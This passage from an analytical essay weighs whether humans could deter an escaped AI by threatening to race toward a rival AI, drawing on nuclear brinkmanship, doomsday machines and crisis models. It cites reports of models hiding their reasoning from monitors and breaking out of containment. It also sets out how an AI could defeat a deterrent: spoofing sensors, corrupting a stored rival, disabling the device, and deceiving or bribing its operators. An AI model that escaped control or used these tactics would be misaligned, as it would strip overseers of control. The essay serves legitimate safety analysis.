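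The abilities needed for escape may go through a similar stretch, where a little more training makes a large difference. They may also include skills that the time horizon doesn't measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models able to finish a work week's worth of checkable tasks still fall short of people when the work requires judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its safety assessment that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

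Progress can also outrun a forecast within weeks. In January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model's time horizon was then about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered her January forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A government that had planned its steps around such a forecast would have taken larger steps than it intended.

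AI that speeds up AI research could make the steps even larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They expect that in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will be able to replace a team of the world's best human researchers. A rival with that ability could help improve itself, so the last weeks of a race might bring far more change than the first weeks.

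Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the same findings as a moderate reason to expect AI progress to speed itself up in this way. But he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down. That would suit brinkmanship, because humans who controlled the chips could set the pace of progress.

### Can anyone measure the weekly risk?

Humans could easily show that they had started a race, since a large training run needs a data centre full of chips and a great deal of electricity. They would find it much harder to show how likely each week's work was to produce a rival AI that no one controls. The incumbent AI needs a rough estimate of that risk for the threat to frighten it by the right amount, and humans need the estimate to know when to stop.

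Kinniment and colleagues report that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they grow. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, although the results were consistent with the existing trend. For the model that upset Cotra's forecast, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that interval spans 13 months of progress.

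ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress. This is a problem for a developer approaching an unknown limit, who would know how fast AI capabilities are growing but not their current level.

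The error could be larger. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI has found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, a rival might be much further from being dangerous than its test scores suggested, and an incumbent that understood this could ignore a race that frightened the rival's builders.

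The danger depends on the rival's abilities, what it would try to do, and whether its builders could stop it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A rival meant to frighten a powerful AI would have to be very capable, so their main reason for reassurance would not apply to it.

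Builders might also learn too late that the danger had grown. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. Time horizons could have doubled between those dates. Anthropic also didn't discover one of the four break-ins it described, from January 2026, until August, because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the relevant ones. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. In a race, the whole confrontation could be over in less than the seven months it took to find the January break-in.

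The rival might also conceal the danger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some of the two companies' internal models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies, say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Someone building a rival would rely on the same sort of evidence to decide whether it was safe to continue for another week.

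None of this stops the incumbent from being afraid, since nobody on Schelling's slope knows the odds of slipping either. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for humans trying to keep the risk small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they aim for a risk of 0.1% a week for ten weeks, or about 1% in total. If the true weekly risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, the total could be 0.1%, 1% or 9.6%, which averages about 3.6%. The average is above 1% because underestimating the risk tenfold adds almost nine percentage points, while overestimating it tenfold removes less than one. Humans who can't measure the risk should act as if it were well above their best guess.

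Those making the threat could try to convince the incumbent by showing it their test results. But Schelling points out that evidence of one's ability to carry out a threat may help the other side defeat it. Companies already face a milder version of this problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Test results detailed enough to convince the incumbent might also show it what to sabotage, and a leak might help other companies finish their own rival AIs. Even detailed results might not convince the incumbent, since researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

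### Slowing down again

Once the hitchhiker throws out his gun, the driver can slow down within seconds and has no further reason to speed. Operators could stop a training run almost as fast by cutting the power, but they would still have the chips, what they had learned, and a partly trained model whose files could be copied. If the run was nine-tenths finished, the incumbent would be making concessions for a pause that humans could end by completing the last tenth.

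Humans could delete a model's files, but they would struggle to prove that no copy survived. Keeping a finished model inside a company wouldn't make it safe either, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

Complying also takes time. The incumbent might have to withdraw from thousands of machines, and humans would want to check that it had. If they kept training the rival until they were satisfied, the danger would keep rising after the incumbent had given way, but if they stopped at the first sign of cooperation, the incumbent could stall. If other developers carried on during a check lasting 3.6 months, their models' time horizons would double at the current pace.

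Those developers might have no reason to stop. In Schelling's Cold War example, American forces went on alert in response to Soviet aggression and could stand down once the Soviets showed restraint. But companies were competing to build powerful AI before the incumbent escaped, and their reasons for competing would remain even if it handed back some stolen machines. In Tan's model, players who are already racing keep going even when they expect to end up worse off.

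### How disunity helps and hurts

Competition among developers does make the threat more believable. A single government might well lose its nerve after the incumbent refused its terms, but the incumbent couldn't count on every company and government in the world doing the same. Suppose that after a refusal each of ten developers had an independent 2% chance of letting a rival loose. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

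1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

This is above the 10% needed to influence an incumbent with X = 9, although no single developer comes close to it.

The trouble is that some of these developers would carry on even if the incumbent complied. Let q be the chance that the developers covered by a deal would let a rival loose if the incumbent defied them. Let s be the chance that the developers outside the deal would do so whatever the incumbent did. As before, the incumbent scores 0 for complying, 1 for defying successfully and −X if a rival gets loose. Complying is worth

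−sX

and defying is worth

(1 − q)(1 − s)(1 + X) − X.

As long as s is below 1, the incumbent does better to comply if

q > 1/(1 + X).

This is Schelling's minimum applied only to the developers a deal would stop. The others drop out of the formula because the incumbent faces the danger from them with or without a deal. If a deal covered five of the ten developers, it would remove a risk of 9.6%, and the incumbent would defy the threat. If it covered six, it would remove 11.4%, and the incumbent would comply. Fifty more developers who ignored every deal would make a rival much more likely without giving humans any more bargaining power.

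Developers outside the deal could still change the outcome if the incumbent were able to attack. In the earlier example, complying with the modest demand was worth 0.75 to the incumbent, attacking was worth 0.70, and a loose rival would cost it 0.6. Complying is therefore worth 0.75 − 0.6s, and attacking becomes the better choice once s passes about 8%. Four developers outside the deal, each with a 2% chance of losing control of a rival, would leave s just below that limit, and a fifth would take it above. (This assumes that one attack could deal with all of them.)

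So developers strengthen the humans' position when they might go too far if the incumbent refused but would reliably stop if it agreed.

### Could anyone stop today?

The leading companies have talked about slowing down more than they have bound themselves to do it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to pace their development. He proposed giving outside evaluators such as METR employee-like access so they could check whether companies kept their commitments, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave METR. An incumbent AI could raise the same objection to any halt that depended on a company's permission.

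Anthropic has also weakened its own promise to stop. The latest version of its safety policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that the risks were under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this change among criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, along with deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei defends the new policy as necessary for flexibility. A company confronting an escaped AI would also find flexibility useful, but the incumbent would want an assurance that binds the company.

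Companies can at least delay training and releases. Anthropic told Mills it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to allow more security work, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Some employees and outside researchers want companies to stop training new models entirely. But each company chose its own delays and can end them, and employees with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

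A government could impose a halt on companies that didn't want one. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) in the magazine *Reason*. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would make a halt harder to impose. By Calvin's account, it seems to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a company from developing or deploying a system.

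An escaped AI would presumably make lawmakers more willing to act. But an American law would not stop developers in China or elsewhere, and the incumbent would want to know about them too. A group of governments that could halt every large training run could give the assurance that the threat requires.

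## Can humans bind themselves with an automatic doomsday device?

Governments that could halt every training run could also halt their own after the incumbent AI refused their terms. The incumbent would expect them to, so it would refuse. An automatic device would avoid this problem by leaving the humans no decision to make after the incumbent chose.

In the earlier case where humans had much to gain, they got 20 from giving in, 60 if the incumbent complied and 0 if the rival was released. Suppose a machine will release the rival if the incumbent refuses, whatever the humans want by then. The incumbent must then either comply or face a rival, so it complies and the humans get 60. The threat works only because the humans can't switch the machine off, which they would still prefer to do after a refusal.

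People who have promised to act may well hesitate. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) includes a general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens. When someone asked Leonid Brezhnev to push a button, he trembled and asked his defense minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

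### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, described an extreme version of the idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a $10 billion device that could do nothing except destroy all human life. It might sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and hundreds of sensors around the United States. The computer would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn called the device almost a caricature and used it to examine what people wanted from a deterrent, without proposing to build it.

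According to a summary by the Hudson Institute, a think tank Kahn helped found, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. Judging from his description, the machine does well on most of these. It threatens everyone, nobody can talk it out of acting, and an enemy can easily understand it. It would also be cheap if it let a country stop worrying about its other defenses. Whether it would resist accidents is less certain, since Kahn calls it ideal only "barring such things as coding errors".

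Kahn rejected the machine because it was not controllable enough. It maximizes the chance that deterrence works, but Kahn insisted on asking what happens if deterrence fails, and a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Replacing the computer with a reliable human operator didn't satisfy him either. He doubted that any Western government would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. He thought most decision-makers would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions to the point of surrender, than build one.

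Kahn also described a version closer to what humans would want against an escaped AI. The "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" would blow up the world if it detected the Soviets committing any act on a long list of forbidden ones. But the Soviets would rush to build a machine with their own list, and the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side from having a machine. Kahn thought building one might be the most provocative thing a country could do short of attacking.

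Some of Kahn's reasons apply less well to humans facing an AI takeover. He thought neither superpower would build the machine, mainly because both were fairly content with the world as it was. People about to lose control of their future would not be. But he also observed that policy-makers would rather die by the enemy's weapons than by their own. Officials might feel the same about a rival AI, even if it did not lower their chances of survival.

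### How automatic was Perimeter?

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which people often call a doomsday machine. It was meant to ensure that the country could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls the Soviet system semi-autonomous. Once someone had activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. A guest in a KPBS radio interview (2009) explained that the system would shut itself off if it could reach them. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to a junior officer in a protected bunker. A Daily Kos blog post (2009) says that three or four officers in the bunker would have launched command rockets, which would then have launched the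 larger missiles.

If explosions had occurred and all communications were down, the machine gave the people in the bunker the authority to launch, but they decided whether to use it. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, stressed this to the journalist Thompson (2009). He said that the Soviets had designed several fully automatic systems before 1985, and that the high command had rejected them all. Thompson was not much reassured, because the people in the bunker would be soldiers alone underground with evidence that the enemy had just destroyed their country.

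This makes Perimeter more like a threat that leaves something to chance than like Kahn's machine. Nobody could be sure what the officers would do, and an attacker would have had to treat retaliation as a serious possibility.

The Soviets kept the system secret, though, which weakened it as a threat. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from a line in *Dr. Strangelove* about this mistake. But frightening the Americans may not have been the main purpose. In a passage from Thompson's article reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another former insider say that the Soviets built the system to deter themselves. A leader who knew that retaliation was guaranteed would feel less pressure to launch at the first warning. The system may still exist, and Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand"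 Alive and Modernized?* relays a Russian news report that it has been modernized.

### Experiments on automated threats

Nobody has tried to win a real crisis by giving a computer control of nuclear weapons, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys. They released a first version in May 2025 as *Out of the Loop Again* and published the final version in January 2026.

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin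 had given the order.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO acted | Willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the UK public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher: 20% strongly opposed NATO action, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the UK public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Slightly higher, but not statistically significant |
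| 117 UK Members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | Support for NATO action about 9 points lower with automation |

The second survey was a harder test because it left out the statements about whether Putin or a computer would have the final say. The MPs read the same wording as the second survey's respondents, but there were too few MPs to split into two groups, so each saw both versions in random order. They might therefore have noticed what the researchers were comparing, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research supporting this kind of design.

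The MPs' answers are puzzling because they became more willing to back down even though they didn't think Russia was more likely to carry out the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can reason with it. Or the MPs may have thought that giving way to something unprecedented would be easier to explain to voters.

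In the first survey, automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points, but the MPs did not see a significantly greater risk of accidents. A higher perceived risk could help the side making the threat, because an opponent may back down to avoid an accident. But if the opponent expects an accident even after backing down, it has less to gain by doing so.

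These effects are modest, and in the first survey 42–47% of people still supported crossing Putin's line. In the scenario, intelligence agencies also confirmed that the system was switched on, which skipped the hardest part of making such a threat. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz say that a real government would struggle to prove its system was on, because it would be unlikely to share the source code, in case the enemy found a weakness, and would have a reason to bluff. Experiments on British voters and politicians are also weak evidence of how a misaligned AI would respond.

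### Could people simply keep their word?

Humans wouldn't need a machine if they could rationally resolve to carry out a threat and then do it. David Gauthier argued in 1984 that this was possible.

*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs the argument as it applies to Kavka's country, which can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Someone who always chooses the act with the best results from that moment on can't form this intention, because he knows he would not retaliate. It is rational for him to become someone who adopts the most useful disposition and then acts on it, since this will probably prevent the attack. But the disposition deters only if he would really act on it. Gauthier concluded that if the attack comes anyway, retaliating is rational too, because it was rational to adopt the disposition to retaliate.

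One objection is that a conclusion isn't true just because it would be useful if it were. Gauthier could answer that rationality differs from truth, since being rational may just mean choosing in ways that serve one's aims. On this view, a person who keeps a useful resolution is more rational than one who could never have made it.

Gauthier said that nobody could consistently accept a policy of deterrence and reject the acts it required. Lewis saw no inconsistency, because forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts with different results.

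Mark Vorobej's objection, which MacIntosh also discusses, is harder for Gauthier to answer because it uses his own rule that people should adopt the most useful disposition. Before an attack, that is the disposition to retaliate, but once the attack has happened, deterrence has failed and the most useful disposition is not to retaliate. A person who follows the rule should therefore change his mind after the attack, and since he can foresee this, he can't sincerely intend to retaliate. Gauthier could reply that the most useful disposition is one that resists such changes of mind, but that disposition also stops being useful after the attack.

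Gauthier later gave up his defense of deterrence. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he compares a promise and a threat between two farmers. If you help me with my harvest because I promised to help with yours, I am better off keeping my promise than if I had never made it, even though I would do better by cheating you. Gauthier thinks this can make it rational to keep the promise. The threat comes in a case where we share the upkeep of a lane, and I threaten to let it fall into ruin if you stop doing your part. If you stop anyway and I carry out the threat, I have no usable lane, so I am worse off than if I had never made the threat and had maintained the lane alone. The reason for keeping the promise therefore doesn't apply to carrying out the threat.

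Gauthier allows an exception for policies. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. But the exception does not cover what he calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. No earlier gains from the policy could make up for that, so he concludes that a rational person can't knowingly and sincerely make such a threat.

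A threat to release a rival that would ruin humanity looks apocalyptic in this sense. If the humans would get 20 points by giving in and 0 if the rival is released, earlier successes could hardly compensate them for ending up with nothing. Gauthier doesn't discuss fractional threats, but his test seems easier for them to pass. A 10% chance of losing those 20 points lowers the humans' expected payoff by 2 points. If the same policy had already won them concessions worth 5 points, they could run the risk and still expect to be better off than if they had never made threats. They would have to stop well before the small risks added up to a large one.

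Lewis thought the puzzle had little to do with real nuclear deterrence. After an attack, a president wouldn't know how much of the country was left, or whether a counterattack might disarm the enemy or stop the war. He could reasonably plan to wait until then to decide whether to retaliate, and his enemy would still have plenty to fear. Humans whose terms an escaped AI had refused might be just as uncertain. Some could sincerely believe that building a rival AI was their last hope, and the escaped AI couldn't be sure they wouldn't act on that belief.

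An automatic device avoids the philosophical dispute. Lewis lists automatic retaliation among the ways to deter without intending to do something irrational, and MacIntosh notes that it can be rational to build a machine whatever one thinks of its later behavior. The humans then only need to decide whether installing the device is wise.

### A standing commitment to race

Kahn, Lewis, and Schwartz and Horowitz wrote about nuclear weapons. Applying their arguments to an AI race is an extrapolation, and the device would have to be different.

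If governments announced early enough that any attempt by an AI to seize power would automatically start a race to build a rival, they would be making a deterrent threat instead of a compellent one. As with Perimeter, a guaranteed response might also calm the humans, who could wait for better evidence instead of racing at the first alarm.

But a computer can launch a missile that people have already built, whereas a training run may take months. During that time, people have to supply electricity and replace broken machines, and any of them could stop. Legislators could repeal a law requiring companies to race. For a response as quick and irrevocable as that of Kahn's doomsday machine, humans would have to train the rival in advance and store it, ready for release. They would then already face the danger they were threatening to create, and the rival would have its own reason to set off the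 alarm.

**False alarms.** Kahn's computer had to count nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else, but detecting attacks has proved difficult. In a 1979 memorandum released by the National Security Archive (2019), William Odom, a White House security official, argued against launching missiles on electronic warnings, writing that the warning systems were "just not good enough". In 1983, a Soviet system wrongly reported an American strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a computer error and didn't pass it on.

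A takeover attempt would be much harder to define. The four break-ins by Anthropic's models might have set off a sensitive alarm, but a less sensitive alarm might miss a real takeover that began the same way.

Invented numbers show how badly a seemingly good alarm could perform. Suppose that a takeover attempt begins in one month out of 1,000, and that the alarm detects 99% of attempts but also goes off in 1% of the months without one. The chance that an alarm is real is

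(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

Ten out of eleven alarms would be false. Someone like Petrov could investigate each one, but an automatic device would respond to them all.

**Interference.** Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hackers could disable an automated nuclear system or use it to start a war between their enemies. An incumbent AI would be an unusually capable hacker with a strong reason to disable the device. It could feed the sensors normal-looking data while it took over, or corrupt the stored rival. Kahn could protect his machine by burying it, but a race needs large data centres, which are hard to hide or defend. Other AIs, or companies that wanted permission to race, might try to trigger the device instead.

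**Knowledge.** The incumbent has to know about the commitment before it acts and believe it is real. An AI might be easier to convince than a foreign government, because it could read the device's code and work out what would happen. But it could also learn from the code how to switch the device off. If humans kept the details secret, the incumbent might dismiss the announcement as a bluff.

**An automatic device would give humans no chance to reconsider.** The takeover attempt might come from one stray copy of the incumbent that the other copies would help to stop. The incumbent might offer generous terms an hour after the trigger, or researchers might discover how to shut the incumbent down. Humans with a free choice would cancel the race in any of these cases. They could program the device to allow exceptions, but the incumbent could try to fake the conditions for each one. The device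 would also need to recognize compliance, or it could punish an AI that had done everything humans asked.

Governments seem unwilling to give machines this kind of authority. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites an American law that calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. It also cites a late 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A reply in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, used thephrase "a recipe for disaster" to describe two writers' proposal for an American version of Dead Hand.

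### Certain disaster or a small risk?

Schelling's black box is also automatic, but each spin of its wheel will probably do nothing. A similar device could respond to a refusal with a single 10% chance of releasing the rival. The table uses the earlier invented values to compare this device with one that always releases the rival after a refusal. The comparison is based on the assumptions that a 10% risk is just enough to make the incumbent comply and that the threat fails one time in ten for other reasons.

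| | No threat | Certain release | 10% chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans' expected result, much to gain | 20 | 54 | 56 |
| Humans' expected result, little to gain | 50 | 49.5 | 54 |
| Chance of a loose rival after a failed threat | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| Chance that a false alarm releases the rival within a year | 0 | 11% | 1.2% |

The first two rows leave out false alarms. The last row uses the alarm described above, which goes off by mistake in 1% of quiet months.

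When humans have much to gain, even certain release is far better for them than making no threat. Most of the benefit comes from being unable to back down, and reducing the risk adds only about 2 points. When humans have little to gain, certain release is slightly worse than no threat, but the smaller risk is worthwhile. In both cases, the smaller risk makes mistakes about a tenth as likely to end in disaster.

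The comparison changes if the incumbent doubts that the device works. Let c be the chance it gives to the device being real and surviving sabotage, and let π be the chance that a working device releases the rival. The incumbent should comply if

cπ > 1/(1 + X).

With X = 9, the right-hand side is 0.10. If the incumbent thinks there is a 50% chance that the device is a bluff or one it can disable, π has to be above 20%. If it puts the chance of a working device below 10%, even certain release won't deter it.

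Humans would therefore be tempted to raise π to make up for the incumbent's doubts about the device. This would be dangerous if the device were more reliable than the incumbent thought. Suppose the incumbent gave the device a one in four chance of working, and humans raised π to 50% to influence it. If the device worked perfectly and the incumbent defied them anyway, they would face a 50% chance of the rival getting loose, when a 10% chance would have been enough if the incumbent had believed them.

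A partly human system might be easier to believe in and less dangerous. As with Perimeter, an alarm could give a small group the authority to start a race without forcing them to use it. With X = 9, the incumbent would have reason to comply even if it thought there was only a one in five chance that the group would start the race and succeed in building a rival. The group could still recognize a false alarm or accept a late surrender. But the incumbent could try to deceive, bribe or threaten them, and the humans setting up the system would have to choose people who might really start the race.

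## What nuclear crises show about brinkmanship

Governments have deliberately raised the risk of nuclear war without handing the decision to a machine. Political scientists have built models of these crises and argued for decades about how often such pressure works. These crises are the closest available cases, although none of the opponents was an AI.

### The highest risk a side will accept

In most of the examples so far, humans made the threat and the incumbent AI responded. In a nuclear crisis, either side can hold out or give in. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) describes a contest in which the risk of disaster keeps rising until one side backs down or events get out of control.

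Let w be what a side gains by winning, s what it loses by backing down and d what it loses in a disaster. If it knew that it could win by running a risk r, it would expect w(1 − r) − dr. It would rather run the risk than back down as long as this is at least −s, which means that

r ≤ (w + s)/(w + d).

Powell calls this limit the side's resolve. With the invented values w = 10, s = 5 and d = 140, resolve is 15/150, or 10%. It would double to 20% if the loss from backing down were 20 instead of 5, and it would fall if the disaster were worse.

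In a real crisis, nobody can be sure that one more step will bring victory. Suppose the next step carries a 2% risk of disaster, and the side in the first example plans to back down afterwards if its opponent hasn't. If q is the chance that the opponent gives way, taking the step is worth

0.02 × (−140) + 0.98 × (10q − 5(1 − q)) = 14.7q − 7.7.

Backing down now is worth −5, so the step is worth taking if q, the chance that the opponent gives way, is above about 18%. If the step carried a 10% risk, the side would have to be certain that its opponent would give way.

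In Powell's model, no crisis occurs when both sides know which of them is more resolute. The less resolute side knows it would lose, so it gives in before running any risk. Crises occur when each side thinks it might outlast the other. Powell compares them to an auction in which everyone pays the second-highest bid. If one side would let the risk reach 15% and the other quits at 6%, both have run a 6% risk.

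Uncertainty also makes each side cautious. In one of Powell's examples, a state with a resolve of 10% sees an even chance that its opponent's resolve is 10% or less. It runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because holding out longer would improve its chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The most determined side does not always win. In an earlier model, from *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988), greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail.

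The same formula applies to the values used earlier for the AI case. An incumbent with X = 9 has a resolve of 1/(1 + X), or 10%, which is also the smallest risk that would make it comply with Schelling's threat. The humans' resolve is 1/(1 + Y), which is 67% when Y = 0.5, about 9% when Y = 10 and about 1% when Y = 100. If both sides knew these numbers, only humans with Y = 0.5 could outlast the incumbent. Those with Y = 10 would quit just before the incumbent would, unless they had a device they couldn't switch off.

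Building the rival AI faster might not help the side making the threat. Powell cites a result by the economist Barry Nalebuff that if a crisis becomes dangerous more quickly, both sides back down sooner and run the same total risk. This result assumes that both sides can see how fast the danger is growing, which would be difficult with a rival AI.

The model also assumes that both sides would rather give in than suffer the disaster. It doesn't apply to humans with nothing left to lose, since no level of risk would make them give in.

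### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles and ordered the navy to stop ships carrying more weapons to the island. On October 24, American forces moved to DEFCON-2, their second-highest level of alert.

Kennedy chose these risks. Pauly and McDermott (2023) point out in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* that the blockade put pressure on the Soviets partly because it might lead to shooting. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell quotes, found that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without either side deliberately starting one. They accepted some risk of this and used it to influence the Soviets, but they were very reluctant to go further. A leader can hate running a risk and still prefer it to backing down, and Powell considers the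 officials' reluctance consistent with brinkmanship.

Other dangers arose without an order from either leader. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters sent up during the incident carried nuclear-tipped missiles, as standard alert procedures required. Soviet forces in Cuba shot down another U-2 without Moscow's permission. American radars, hastily turned to face south, produced several false warnings of missiles. Schelling had accidents like these in mind when he described the brink as a slope on which anyone might slip.

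The crisis ended with a trade. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the United States to promise not to invade Cuba and to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy was willing to promise publicly not to invade. On the evening of October 27, his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove the missiles from Turkey within months, but that the Soviets could not present this as part of a deal. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The Americans had removed theirs from Turkey by the following April.

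Pauly and McDermott give the usual explanation of the Cuban missile crisis, that Khrushchev was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the risk of escalation. However, Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, conclude that both governments achieved some success. The danger seems to have made both leaders eager to settle, and Kennedy gave up more than he admitted. The crisis is good evidence that shared risk can make an opponent negotiate, but weaker evidence that it can win concessions without offering any in return. Humans who modelled their threat on the crisis should expect to offer the incumbent something too.

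A secret promise would be harder to conceal than Kennedy's was, because every developer covered by the deal would have to know about it.

### People still have to choose

Schelling thought the uncertainty in brinkmanship had to come from something outside the threatener's control. Pauly and McDermott object that accidents alone don't start nuclear wars. After Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba, Kennedy still had to decide whether to retaliate, and he chose not to. Even if a nuclear weapon went off by mistake, somebody would have to order a response. They therefore compare the brink to a cliff with ledges, where a climber who slips will probably land on a ledge and then have to choose whether to climb back up or go further down.

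They argue that much of the chance comes from how people make this choice. A leader may panic, want revenge or act on a false alarm. He may also lose control of others, such as officers with authority to fire. An opponent who knows this can't count on him to act sensibly. Before Pearl Harbor, General Hideki Tojo told Japan's prime minister that a man sometimes has to jump off a temple veranda with his eyes closed.

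This is another answer to the objection that humans would cancel the rival after a refusal. People who had just watched an AI seize their data centres might keep building the rival out of fear or anger, even if they could still stop.

A nuclear accident becomes a nuclear war only if someone decides to fire back, but a rival AI could escape from its data centre without anyone choosing to release it. In this respect, the AI race fits Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance better than nuclear war does.

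Pauly and McDermott also describe two common mistakes that could make such a race more dangerous. Leaders tend to overestimate their control over events, so they may underestimate the risk of accidents. They also tend to see an opponent as more united than it is. Humans might mistake an attack by one stray copy of the incumbent for a policy shared by all the copies, and respond by speeding up the race.

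Kennedy and Khrushchev had both lived through a world war, and each could imagine what the other feared. An escaped AI could learn a lot about how frightened people behave by reading what they have written. Humans would have much less evidence for predicting the AI's behavior, and might not recognize the signs that it was about to back down or attack.

### Do nuclear threats work?

One crisis can't show how often such pressure succeeds. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann compared threats from countries with and without nuclear weapons, first in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and then in *Standoffs*, a chapter of a 2017 book. Their data cover 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Some threats involved several countries, so there were 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. A threat counted as a success only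 if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force.

| | Nuclear challenger | Non-nuclear challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Predicted success with other factors held constant | 29% | 41% |
| Challengers that made a show of force | 78% | 74% |

The 12-point gap in predicted success is not statistically significant, so the data don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. But they also give no sign that the weapons help. Challengers succeeded 16% of the time when only they had nuclear weapons, and 33% of the time in all other cases.

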